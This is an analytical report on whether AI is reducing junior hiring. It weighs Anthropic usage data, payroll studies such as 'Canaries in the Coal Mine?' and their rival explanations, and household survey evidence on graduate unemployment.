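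Even a 2.2% saving in working time could affect beginners' job prospects. In a firm with 1,000 employees, it is equivalent to the time of 22 people. Because the hours are scattered across hundreds of jobs, the firm can't easily dismiss 22 employees, but it can hire 22 fewer people. If it normally takes on 100 beginners a year and makes the whole adjustment there, its junior hiring falls by 22% that year. It could equally use the time to produce more, in which case hiring might not fall at all.

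Nearly 14,000 workers in the survey also saw the ten tasks that O*NET rates most important in their occupation, and said which they performed and which they used AI for. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. But fewer than 3% of tasks are done with AI by most of the workers who perform them, and no task exceeds 70%. Preparing research reports, a common junior assignment, is near the top at 60.7%.

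Actual use often differs from what exposure scores predict. Anthropic calculates that the score devised by Eloundou and colleagues averages 90% for office and administrative occupations. Yet only 16.8% of medical secretaries and administrative assistants use AI, against a predicted 61%. The St. Louis Fed economists suggest that privacy rules and the consequences of errors limit AI use in work with sensitive records, and they see the same pattern in checking documents for accuracy and compliance. People who have used AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks than newer users do, so workers may extend it to more tasks even if the models stop improving.

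### Delegated and assisted use

None of these figures distinguishes a worker who asks for help with a paragraph from one who hands over the whole report. Anthropic tries to make this distinction in its Economic Index, which classifies samples of real conversations with Claude. A conversation counts as automated if the user hands over a task with little further input, as in "translate this document", or only sends back corrections. It counts as augmented if the user and Claude work through the task together.

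In the index's November 2025 data, Anthropic classified 52% of conversations on Claude.ai, its chat service, as augmented and 45% as automated. In the previous report, automation was slightly ahead, at 49% to 47%. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that augmentation was 53% in the next sample, which Anthropic (2026) took between 5 and 12 February. So Claude.ai users have not moved steadily towards handing over whole tasks.

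Companies that build Claude into their own software delegate more to it. In September 2025, Anthropic found that automation made up 77% of this use. The share had fallen sharply by February, but PPC Land attributes the fall to a change in how the index classifies workflows, so it isn't good evidence that companies began delegating less.

Chat data also capture a smaller share of delegation than they used to. In the June edition of the index, Anthropic (2026) rated how much autonomy Claude had in making decisions, from 1 to 5. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, its coding agent, than in chat and Cowork, its agent for office work. About two-thirds of that difference came from people delegating more within the same tasks. A typical blog post took 13 rounds of conversation in chat or Cowork but one human prompt in Claude Code. The share of automated chats could therefore stay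 flat even if delegation overall rose substantially.

The logs don't record what happens after the conversation, when someone may spend an hour editing a "delegated" report or throw it away. In an Anthropic (2025) survey, 1,250 professionals described their work with AI as more collaborative than it appeared in the logs. HackerNoon reports that the researchers considered later editing as one explanation. Another is that people see themselves as collaborating even when the model does nearly everything. The logs also don't show whether a junior would otherwise have done the task.

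For its June report, Anthropic surveyed about 9,700 regular Claude users and linked their answers to their use of Claude. More than a third gave a junior colleague a greater than 60% chance of losing their job within a year, while only 10% thought they were likely to lose their own. Users in their first year of work put the share of their tasks that AI could do about ten percentage points higher than users with 15 or more years of experience did. The sample is far from typical, since about 30% work in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of US employees. Users may know their own tasks well but have much less information about whether their employer plans to dismiss someone else.

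### Employers on junior hiring

Reports differ on whether employers plan to keep hiring beginners. Gibson (2026), in *AI automation is having an impact on entry-level hiring*, reported in July that many executives had stopped hiring for entry-level positions as AI and automation took over the work. In October, Human Resources Director's *Early-career hiring remains fundamental despite AI threat* (2026) reported that most firms would continue to hire for such positions. Both reports would be right if, for example, 30% of firms stopped and 70% continued. A firm that cuts its intake from 50 beginners to 20 also still counts as hiring, so a useful survey would record the number of juniors hired each year.

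Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 US companies that use Claude. *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) reports that two-thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, but only two described someone losing a job because the position was eliminated. Most of the reduction came from companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would otherwise have needed. About a third came from not replacing people who resigned. Ten companies said they had hired more because of AI, mainly to introduce the tools.

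This is close to the sequence Axios described in 2025, with layoffs last, and it suggests that layoff counts will miss most of the effect. Some of the effect won't appear in US employment data at all, because many of the companies had cut back on contractors, especially offshore. *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the companies mostly used AI to increase output.

Two of the cases concern work that beginners often do. One company introduced an agent to check documents against its approval rules and then cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90%. Because the rules are written down, this work is unusually easy to check, so it fits Karpathy's view of which work AI will take over first. The other company decided it could manage without junior analysts because its executives could now use AI to query its databases themselves. Neely points out that analysts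 learn what to question in the results by writing and defending such queries. An executive who has never learned this may not notice when a query leaves out half the customers.

Anthropic's researchers chose all 58 companies from its customers for variety and do not present them as representative. Companies that tried AI and gave it up were unlikely to be included. The two-thirds figure therefore applies to committed users, and the share among all employers is probably lower.

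### Anthropic's own junior staff

Anthropic has also published an account of its own junior hiring, the most detailed from any single firm. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that juniors make up a shrinking share of the firm's technical hires. According to figures quoted in Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), that share fell from 27% in early 2025 to 9%, and juniors' share of technical staff fell from 21% to 14%. Advertisements for junior posts fell especially sharply after December 2025.

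But Anthropic tripled in size, and it hires more technical staff than before. If its technical departments also tripled, the number of juniors in them doubled, from 21 to 42 for every 100 people the departments had at the start. The number of junior hires would have fallen only if total technical hiring grew less than threefold. The figures therefore show that Anthropic increasingly prefers experienced people, but not that it employs fewer juniors.

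The preference seems to be connected with AI. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, said the company was hiring more people with long experience "because the returns on intuition are much greater than before", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*. By August 2026, the agents that employees directed had worked six hours for every hour the employees worked. Even outside the technical departments, employees would need half the working week to read everything their agents produced. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck, and hiring managers now put more weight on judgement and autonomy. A beginner adds attention too, but a manager may not trust a beginner to tell which results need a closer look.

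Anthropic is an extreme case. Most of the agents in the survey by Pan and colleagues stop for a person to intervene within ten steps. Anthropic's staff build the model, have long experience using it and work largely on software, where tests catch many errors. The company also benefits if customers believe its product can replace labour. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) relays the Guardian's report that outside researchers questioned the study's motives and framing because it came out shortly before an expected stock market listing.

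### Stated reasons and causes

A manager can reliably report that the firm planned to hire 40 reviewers and then hired three, and what the discussion was about. But even an honest manager may be wrong about whether the firm would have hired all 40 without AI, because that is a judgement about something that didn't happen. Sales may have slowed in the same quarter, or the original plan may have been too ambitious.

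Firms also have motives to misstate AI's role in job cuts. Blaming layoffs on AI impresses investors more than admitting to having hired too many people three years earlier. A company may also cut staff to pay for AI, including data centres, rather than because AI is doing their work. Conversely, a firm that has replaced people with AI may call the change a reorganisation to avoid bad publicity. Hiring freezes attract less attention than layoffs or reorganisations, so firms may be more candid about them.

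Better evidence would connect hiring decisions to the work by showing who used to do a task, whether an agent now does it to the same standard, how much checking the agent's work needs, and whether hiring fell more for that task than for similar ones without an agent. Anthropic's study partly does this. According to *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026), an article from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, junior numbers grew more slowly in the roles where employees used Claude for more complex work. This would happen if AI were reducing the need for juniors, but also if the most difficult roles both used Claude heavily and needed experienced people anyway.

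The same article reports an internal survey from April 2026 in which about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI. So even at Anthropic, most of these managers did not report that AI had reduced their hiring.

### McCrory's assessment and Amodei's forecast

If reduced hiring had already become widespread and severe, it might show up in national statistics. In July 2026 Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in a summary of 18 months of the company's research that "we don't see significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market". Lichtenberg sets out the evidence: unemployment stood at 4.2% in June, there were about as many job openings as unemployed people, and the employment rate for people of prime working age was near its highest in decades. Unemployment had also risen no more among workers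 whose jobs contain many tasks that people automate with Claude than among other workers.

Amodei's forecast about entry-level jobs and unemployment runs until May 2030. McCrory's evidence rules out only the fastest version, in which the losses would have come within about a year. He predicts that AI won't noticeably raise unemployment by mid-2027, but that covers less than half of the remaining period. Both forecasts could be right if the effects arrive late and suddenly, though a forecast that allows for this is hard to test before its deadline.

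Lichtenberg argues that if AI were already replacing entry-level consultants, lawyers and analysts at the pace Amodei described, McCrory's comparison of occupations should show some divergence. That is doubtful for beginners. US statistics assign unemployed people to the occupation of their last job, so a graduate who has never had a job isn't included in any occupation's unemployment rate. A graduate who wanted to be an analyst but works in a café counts as employed. Also, if juniors make up a tenth of an occupation and their unemployment rate doubles from 5% to 10%, the rate for the whole occupation rises by only half a percentage point, which is easy to miss in survey data. McCrory also co-wrote both Anthropic studies of hiring, which are consistent with the comparison because a firm that stops recruiting can reduce opportunities for beginners for some time before unemployment rises.

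McCrory attributes the small effect to AI's "stubbornly jagged" abilities, which mean that complex work still needs people to direct the systems and catch their errors. He notes that users who know more about a subject succeed more often with Claude and recover better when it goes wrong. This is a good reason to doubt that AI will replace whole professions, but it also gives firms another reason to prefer experienced staff to trainees.

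### Forecasts for a much harder target

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the round held between 20 April and 11 May. In that round, the institute asked when the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

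Those dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and both groups gave that a median probability of 80%. Under the same assumption, the experts gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039. Multiplying the medians gives a very rough overall chance of 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

The 2050 forecast is for a system far more capable than a junior employee, so it isn't a forecast of when AI will threaten office jobs. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. A model that could do everything a first-year auditor does would fall well short if it couldn't also run a difficult audit better than most partners. A model that beat the best auditors, lawyers and programmers but only matched the average psychotherapist wouldn't qualify either. A firm deciding whether to hire a trainee needs to know only whether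 AI can do that trainee's tasks, and may be content with adequate work.

The panel's definition allows the system to cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour, so AGI could arrive under that definition without being worth buying for a business's ordinary work.

The wording also complicates the forecast, because the panellists predicted when most of them would agree that AGI exists, which might be years after it is built. An earlier question from the Forecasting Research Institute also asked people to predict the panel's opinion. Critics objected to that question, and the institute corrected its report of the results.

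Another question in the same round, closer to junior work, was when a model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours, as measured by METR. The median expert gave even odds of this by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. At that success rate, a supervisor would still have to find the one in five tasks that failed.

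The forecasters may have been much too cautious. They expected the longest 80% horizon to reach between 3 and 4 hours by the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Naam's indirect estimate for the best models on 1 September was 26.7 hours. If the true figure was at least a third of that, models passed eight hours in the year of the survey, at least on the kind of task METR uses.

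## Payroll and career records of young workers

Payroll records show how many people of each age firms employ in each occupation, so they can reveal a fall in junior hiring that occupational unemployment rates miss. The best-known payroll study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) of Stanford University, follows young workers in the jobs that AI could affect most. The first version appeared in August 2025, and a revision a year later added data through June 2026.

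The records come from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ more than 26 million people in the United States. Brynjolfsson and colleagues keep only firms that appear in every month from January 2021 to June 2026, and only full-time employees under 70, which leaves between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month. Following the same firms throughout prevents new ADP clients from looking like a burst of hiring, but it leaves out start-ups and firms that closed. The sample overrepresents large employers and occupations with high AI exposure.

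They sort occupations into quintiles by the exposure score of Eloundou and colleagues. Software developers and customer service representatives fall in the most exposed quintile, and home health aides in the two least exposed. In the monthly version of the data that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab publishes, the most exposed quintile has 38% of the workers and the least exposed has 6%.

### How a fall of 11% becomes a gap of 19%

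The first of the study's six findings is that AI has not caused widespread job loss. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment in the sample grew by about 6%. Even in the most exposed quintile it grew by about 4%.

The second concerns workers aged 22 to 25. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed quintiles and grew by about 10% in the other three. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report the shortfall relative to keeping pace:

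$$1 - \frac{0.89}{1.10} \approx 0.19$$

Suppose exposed occupations employed 1,000 young people in November 2022. By June 2026 they employed 890, but they would have employed 1,100 if they had grown like the other occupations. The shortfall is 210 people, or 19% of 1,100. The decline in employment accounts for 110 of them, and the absence of growth accounts for the other 100. The 19% therefore measures the gap between two groups of occupations, not the share of young workers in exposed jobs who lost them. Across all occupations, employment at these ages fell by only 1.9%. Older workers show no comparable gap.

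A gap of this kind can also open without anyone being out of work. If two groups have 1,000 jobs each, and 50 people who would have become junior analysts take less exposed jobs instead, the groups end up with 950 and 1,050 workers. That is a gap of 9.5% with no change in total employment. In the ADP sample, growth elsewhere offset most but not all of the fall in exposed jobs.

The third finding is that the gap keeps widening. The first version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) led with a decline of 13%, and the November 2025 version raised the figure to 16%. Both numbers came from a regression that adjusts for changes affecting each firm as a whole. The 19% figure has no such adjustment, so it is not directly comparable with them. The unadjusted gap was already 15% in July 2025, when the regression gave 13%, so it has grown by four percentage points since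 then, not six.

### Fewer hires

The gap arose because firms hired fewer newcomers. The rate at which young people in exposed occupations left or lost their jobs fell after 2022, at least as much as it did for young people in the least exposed occupations. This fits what companies told Anthropic's researchers about plans to hire less.

The fifth finding is the closest the study comes to evidence about AI itself. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic data that classify Claude conversations as automated or augmented (collaborative), and compared occupations on automated use, augmented use and total use at once. Where the automated share was one standard deviation higher, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower at ages 22 to 25, about 4 points lower at ages 26 to 30, and less than 1 point lower above age 40. Where the augmented share was higher, young workers showed no such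 shortfall, and employment among workers in their forties grew slightly faster, by about 2 points.

Interest rates or remote work would be unlikely to produce that pattern. Still, the measure describes what Claude's users do with an occupation's tasks, and those users may not work for the firms in the ADP sample. It can't show that a particular employer gave an agent the work of a trainee it decided not to hire.

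Pay has moved much less than employment. ADP records base pay but not bonuses, overtime, commissions or shares, so the data could miss some adjustment in well-paid occupations. Base pay may also be slow to respond.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI affects beginners and spares their older colleagues because it substitutes for codified knowledge, which people can write down and teach, and complements tacit knowledge, which they pick up through practice. An accounting trainee, for example, arrives knowing the rules for recording a disputed invoice but takes years to learn which supplier will settle after a phone call. To test the idea, the researchers had a language model, GPT-5.4-mini, rate 7,514 job titles from 1 to 10 on each kind of knowledge. Young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge, and experienced workers' employment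 grew faster in those that rely on tacit knowledge.

The result for young workers disappears after controlling for the share of people in each occupation who have degrees. This is hardly surprising, because the rating model's instructions defined codified knowledge largely as what formal education teaches. The result for experienced workers remains after the same adjustment. On this evidence, the part of the idea about codified knowledge is plausible but can't be distinguished from a general slump in graduate jobs.

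Work that draws on codified knowledge can also be hard to check. Legal research relies on written rules, for example, but a legal memo is harder to score than a ledger. Brynjolfsson and colleagues nevertheless link the two, suggesting that AI may be taking over the "checkable, process-intensive tasks that historically justified entry-level headcount". If so, the jobs at risk are close to the ones that developers can most easily turn into RL training tasks.

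### Interest rates

Critics have proposed several other causes. The August 2026 revision tests most of them by adding one occupational characteristic at a time to a regression. The table shows the change in young people's employment in the most exposed quintile relative to the least exposed, in percentage points, from November 2022 to June 2026.

| Adjusted for | Firms present since 2018 | Firms present since 2021 |
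|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Share of job advertisements offering remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Whether the job can be done from home | −17.3 | −17.1 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −5.9 (not significant) |
| Interest rates, remote advertisements and degrees | −8.0 (not significant) | −5.1 (not significant) |

*Looking for the Ladder*, by two economists at Google (Iscenko and Curto Millet, 2026), gives the most developed rival account. The US central bank began raising interest rates in March 2022, and job advertisements for exposed occupations peaked that spring, more than six months before ChatGPT was released. By June 2023, almost half of the decline that the first version of *Canaries* recorded in young people's employment in software and customer service had already happened. Few firms could have reorganised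 their work around AI by then, because OpenAI had opened ChatGPT's programming interface to other companies only in March 2023 and did not launch a version with corporate data protection until August. Exposed occupations are also concentrated in information, finance and professional services, which Iscenko and Curto Millet consider especially sensitive to the cost of capital.

They also offer an explanation for the age pattern. Older age groups are replenished as younger colleagues age into them, but the 22-to-25 group depends on new hires. If an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65 hires nobody and dismisses nobody for a year, its youngest group shrinks by a quarter while the older groups stay the same size. A general hiring freeze can therefore produce the same age pattern as a technology that mainly affects young workers.

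Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) replied in February in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*. They used published estimates of how strongly employment in each occupation responds to interest rates, and found that the occupations most exposed to AI tend to be less sensitive to rates. Construction, for instance, is very sensitive to rates but hardly exposed to AI. As the table shows, adjusting for this sensitivity leaves the gap almost unchanged.

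The adjustment for interest-rate sensitivity is weaker evidence against Iscenko and Curto Millet than it appears. The sensitivity estimates come from rate changes before 2020, mostly reflect industries that make goods, and don't distinguish young workers from old. They may miss how the 2022 rate increases affected software firms and banks. If so, the adjustment would change the results little even if Iscenko and Curto Millet were right.

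A better argument is that the gap has persisted. It kept widening through June 2026, even though interest rates had stopped rising and later fell. "Whatever it is, it's not going away," Brynjolfsson told Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘It’s not going away’*.

Even this needs care, because a single, lasting cut in hiring also shrinks the age group gradually as workers grow older. Suppose exposed occupations hire 100 people aged 22 every year and keep them, so that 400 are aged 22 to 25. If hiring drops permanently to 80 a year, the group shrinks to 380 after one year, then to 360, 340 and 320. A single cut in 2022 would therefore produce a gap that widens steadily until 2026 and then stops widening. In reality, some people also join at 24 or leave at 23, so the adjustment would be quicker and less regular.

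A steadily widening gap therefore shows that hiring has not recovered, which suggests that interest rates are not the whole explanation, but it doesn't show that the cause is getting stronger. There is some evidence that it is, since Lichtenberg reports that young people's employment in highly exposed occupations fell by 2.8% to April 2024 and by more than 4% a year after that, which is more acceleration than a single cut in hiring would produce. The next year or two of data should be more informative. If the gap is still growing at the end of 2027, firms must have cut hiring again.

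### Technology firms and the pandemic

When Brynjolfsson and colleagues removed all computer occupations, their estimate of the gap for young workers hardly changed. Removing technology firms instead made it only slightly smaller. These results suggest that the gap is not simply due to technology companies hiring heavily during the pandemic and then cutting back. They also suggest that the cause was not a 2022 US tax change that made software development more expensive, since it would have affected the same firms.

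Employment at ages 22 to 25 in the most exposed quintile fell most steeply in the states where people use Claude most, by about 19%. One would expect this if AI were responsible, but states that adopt AI early probably differ in many other ways, including how common remote work is.

The pandemic also distorted the comparison outside technology, and this is harder to correct for. Exposed occupations held up much better than others in 2020, and by the middle of that year the gap had moved about 13 percentage points in their favour. By November 2022 they had returned roughly to their relative position of 2018 and 2019, and they have since fallen about 17 points below it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that a return to normal would have stopped at the old level.

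Exposed occupations were losing ground about as fast before ChatGPT's release as after it, which is hard to explain if ChatGPT started the decline. They fell 13 points between mid-2020 and November 2022, or about 0.45 points a month, and 17 points in the next 43 months, or about 0.4 a month. The earlier fall has an obvious cause, since shops and restaurants were reopening and hiring. Perhaps AI took over just as that effect ran out. Or something else may have been pulling exposed jobs down the whole time, and the recovery from the pandemic hid when it began. The paper acknowledges that, because of these earlier trends, the gap can't be read as a causal effect.

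### Remote work

A firm whose staff work from home may find it harder to train beginners and prefer experienced workers. Since many jobs exposed to AI are office jobs, remote work could produce much the same gap as AI.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations with higher AI exposure, both among those that people can do from home and among those they can't. Bank tellers, receptionists and bookkeeping clerks have fairly high exposure but usually work on site, so remote work can't be the whole reason firms hire fewer of them.

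Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler used online career profiles and reached the opposite conclusion. In their data, the link between AI exposure and a falling junior share of new hires largely disappears once they account for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran nearly the same regression on the ADP records and found that the link to AI grew stronger while the link to remote work shrank. From 2019 to 2025, the junior share of hires fell 1.5 percentage points more in occupations one standard deviation more exposed to AI.

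They attribute the disagreement to differences between the samples. The definitions of junior also differ, since the ADP version uses age and the other uses a seniority label that a data company assigns. Until someone applies both definitions to both sets of records, remote work remains a serious possible explanation for part of the gap.

### Education

Education is the only characteristic that substantially changes the estimate. Controlling for the share of workers with degrees reduces it from 18 points to 9 among firms present since 2018, and from 19 to 6 among firms present since 2021, where it is no longer statistically significant.

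Which figure is the better estimate depends on why degrees matter. Students who graduated after 2020 spent part of their education in disrupted classes, and employers may have found them less well prepared. If something like that hurt graduates in general, the smaller figure is the better estimate of what AI might have done. But if AI replaces the kind of knowledge that universities teach, removing the effect of education also removes some of the effect of AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two figures as the ends of a range.

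Adjusting for education is difficult because no occupation in the least exposed quintile has more than 35% graduates, so few occupations differ in exposure but have similar levels of education. Among occupations in which over 70% of workers have degrees, employment at ages 22 to 25 is falling almost regardless of exposure, which suggests that at least some of the decline is unrelated to exposure. Among those in which under 30% have degrees, employment at those ages is growing in the least exposed occupations and falling in the most exposed, and the difference extends to workers up to age 30. Poor preparation at university can't explain this difference.

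### Comparisons inside the same firm

Comparing occupations within a firm is another way to account for interest rates and other shocks. If a bank freezes all hiring, the freeze affects exposed and unexposed jobs equally, so the comparison shows no difference. The 13% and 16% figures came from this method.

In their February reply, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported that the decline within firms becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and that other factors caused at least part of the earlier falls. Both findings weaken the case and support much of what Iscenko and Curto Millet had argued about timing, though not their conclusion about the later years.

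The estimates changed in August 2026 after the team improved how it matches job titles to occupations. Under the first version's rules for selecting firms, the estimate for the most exposed quintile fell from 11.7 log points to 5.3 and lost statistical significance. (A log point is close to a percentage point when changes are small.) Under looser rules, it is 6.8 and significant. The estimate for the second most exposed quintile is between 11 and 13 under either set of rules. If exposure to AI drives the decline, the most exposed occupations should have fallen furthest, so this ordering is hard to explain unless the exposure score ranks occupations badly near the top.

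The paper now leads with the simple 19% figure because it needs no modelling choices. This is defensible for a description, but the headline figure no longer excludes the firm-wide shocks that critics had raised.

The ADP sample may also be unrepresentative. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment in the most exposed quintile fell behind the least exposed by about 13 points in the ADP records, but by only about 2 in the American Community Survey, a large government household survey. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) likewise found no significant relative rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026. Within professional, information and financial services, however, the gap was 23 points in the ADP records and 21 in the survey. These industries contain much of the junior knowledge work, so the ADP records are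 more credible evidence about trainee analysts than about young workers in general.

In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary for general readers, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) ask whether AI is causing the changes and answer, "We cannot yet answer that question definitively." Their evidence makes a simple business-cycle explanation unlikely for the most recent years, but it doesn't establish how much of the remaining change is due to AI, remote work or a weak market for graduates.

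### Career records at firms that adopt AI

High exposure doesn't mean an employer uses AI. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Harvard economists Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) tried to identify the employers that do. They used LinkedIn profiles collected by the data company Revelio Labs, which cover about 66 million people at 281,111 US firms from 2015 to early 2025, along with nearly 200 million job advertisements from the same firms.

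Hosseini and Lichtinger identify adopters from job advertisements. A keyword search for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "prompt engineering" found about 603,000 advertisements. A language model then classified each by whether the firm wanted someone to build generative AI into its own work or merely mentioned the technology. About 132,000 were for these "GenAI integrator" jobs. Firms that posted at least one count as adopters. There are 10,433 of them, 3.7% of the firms studied, with about 16% of the jobs. As a check, Hosseini and Lichtinger examined employees' descriptions of their own positions on LinkedIn. Mentions of generative AI rose by about 3.5 percentage points at adopters and 0.7 at other firms.

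Until the end of 2022, junior employment moved in parallel at adopters and other firms. From the first quarter of 2023 it fell at adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower relative to the other firms. Senior employment at adopters kept growing. Hosseini and Lichtinger then compared juniors with seniors inside each firm, which removes the effects of firm-wide factors, and again found a drop of about 9%. The decline was concentrated in occupations with high exposure. As in the payroll records, the decline came from reduced hiring, while separations of juniors fell.

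In adopters' job advertisements, tasks with high exposure became less common in junior vacancies after ChatGPT's release, but not in senior ones. The decline for juniors is only marginally significant. Tasks that used to belong to senior staff did not move into junior vacancies, so the advertisements provide no evidence that beginners with AI tools are taking over more advanced work.

The main difficulty is that adopters are very different from other firms. They average 546 employees, compared with 108 for the rest, and 24% of them are in the information sector, compared with 6% of the others. Hosseini and Lichtinger allow for industry trends that affect juniors and seniors differently, and find no evidence that juniors at adopters react more strongly to changes in monetary policy. These checks do not rule out influences specific to juniors at certain kinds of firm. Remote work is an obvious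 one, because earlier research suggests that firms that went remote were later more likely to adopt generative AI. Lambert and Schindler, who also used career profiles from Revelio, found that remote work explained most of the decline.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention some general objections to comparing adopters with other firms. Firms choose whether to adopt, researchers measure adoption poorly, firms may act before they adopt, and people whom adopters don't hire may find work at the firms in the comparison group. Because of this last possibility, some of the missing jobs behind the 9% may not be real losses. Even if all of them were, adopters employ roughly an eighth of the juniors in the sample, so the loss would be only about 1% of junior jobs across all the firms.

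Measurement is a particular problem in the main comparison, which counts a firm as an adopter throughout if it ever advertised for an integrator. Before 2023 only about 30 firms a month posted their first such vacancy, so perhaps 500 of the eventual 10,433 had done so by the end of 2022. The decline at these firms therefore began before the great majority had advertised for anyone to install the technology, and some wouldn't for another two years.

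Hosseini and Lichtinger have two answers. First, they also compare firms by the time since their first integrator vacancy, and find that junior employment starts to fall about two quarters after it and is 8% lower after eight. This is better evidence, although the data end in March 2025, so the eight-quarter figure rests on the small group of firms that adopted by early 2023. Second, they suggest that firms cut hiring in anticipation. A firm that expects to automate a job within two years has good reason not to fill it now, since leaving a post vacant is easier than dismissing someone later. Mentions of AI in companies' calls with investors tripled between late 2022 and mid-2023, which fits that account, but they can't test it with their data.

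If managers reduced junior hiring because they expected automation, before AI could do the work, the early fall is evidence of what they believed in 2023. They may have overestimated AI, and Hosseini and Lichtinger note that junior hiring could then recover.

### A gap that predates reasoning models

Neither study can separate the effect of reinforcement learning (RL) on checkable tasks from that of generative AI in general. The first ChatGPT was trained with RL on predicted human preferences, and the reasoning models o1 and R1 appeared only in September 2024 and January 2025. Agents that could carry out long office tasks came later.

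Most of the measured decline came before agents trained with reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks could have mattered much. The 9% decline that Hosseini and Lichtinger found had built up by mid-2024. In the ADP records, the gap between the most and least exposed quintiles averaged 13 points in 2024 and reached about 20 by mid-2026, so nearly two-thirds of it was already there in 2024. The remaining third developed as these agents spread, but it could equally be the delayed result of earlier hiring cuts, as in the example where a single cut takes four years to work through the age group.

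The exposure score doesn't help distinguish these, because it ignores whether a program can check the result. A sharper test would compare occupations that have similar exposure scores but differ in how easily developers could train a model to do the work. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's index could be used to measure that difference. If RL has begun to replace beginners, employment since 2025 should have fallen faster among young payroll clerks and proofreaders, whose occupations are near the top of that index, than among young workers in equally exposed occupations where the work is hard to score.

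## Household surveys and national registers

Payroll records cover people who have jobs, so they can't show what happens to a graduate whom nobody hires. Household surveys can, because interviewers also talk to people without work. In the summer of 2026, the main US survey showed no significant rise in graduate unemployment, which is compatible with payroll records showing young people's employment in exposed occupations 19% behind that in other occupations.

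### Recent graduates in summer 2026

The US government measures unemployment with the Current Population Survey (CPS), which covers about 60,000 households a month. Fairlie and Wu used it to study people aged 22 to 25 who have left education with a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification. They looked at June, July and August, when most new graduates start looking for work. In earlier years the group's unemployment rate was nearly two percentage points higher in those months than in the rest of the year, so summer rates can be fairly compared only with those of other summers.

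They also thought the summer of 2026 might be the first with a detectable effect, because more firms were using AI and the models had improved. Larry Fink, head of the investment company BlackRock, had worried that the class of 2026 could face the highest graduate unemployment in years.

TechSpot's *The AI job apocalypse hasn't hit recent college grads* (2026) gives Fairlie and Wu's unemployment rate for recent college graduates as 7.3% in summer 2026, compared with 6.3% in 2022 and 7.8% in 2024. The rate didn't rise significantly relative to that of graduates aged 30 to 49 or of people aged 22 to 25 without degrees.

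The official definition of unemployment generally requires a person to have looked for work in the past four weeks. It leaves out a graduate who gave up after 400 applications, or who is moving to another city and hasn't started looking. Fairlie and Wu added everyone who wants a job but isn't looking, a group they call the "sidelined unemployed". This raises the rate by nearly two points. For example, if 73 of 1,000 graduates in the labour force are unemployed, and another 20 outside it want work but aren't looking, the expanded rate is 93 out of 1,020, or 9.1%. The expanded rate showed no significant increase in summer 2026 either, so the official rate probably doesn't omit a surge in discouraged graduates.

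Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations that can be done remotely. Comparisons by occupation are harder to make for graduates, though, because those who have never had a job have no recorded occupation.

### How large a rise the survey could miss

A change that isn't statistically significant may still be real, because recent graduates are a small part of the CPS sample. Households also stay in the survey for several months in a row, so many of the graduates interviewed in July had also been interviewed in June. A second interview with the same jobseeker adds little information.

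Suppose each summer's sample is worth 2,000 independent graduates in the labour force, which is a rough guess for a survey of this size. The standard error of the change from 2022 to 2026 is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.073 \times 0.927}{2000} + \frac{0.063 \times 0.937}{2000}} \approx 0.008$$

or 0.8 percentage points. The rate rose by 1.0 point, with a 95% margin of about 1.6 points either way, so the true change could be anything from a fall of 0.6 to a rise of 2.6. Doubling the sample would reduce the margin only to 1.1 points. With 2,000 graduates, a true rise of one point would be statistically significant about one time in four. It would take a rise of about 2.2 points for the survey to detect it four times in five.

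Fairlie and Wu use four earlier summers instead of one, which reduces the noise, but subtracting the change in a comparison group adds some back. Under any reasonable assumption about the sample, they would very probably have detected a rise in graduate unemployment from 7% to 10%. They could easily have missed a rise from 7% to 8%, which would still mean one more unemployed graduate for every seven already unemployed.

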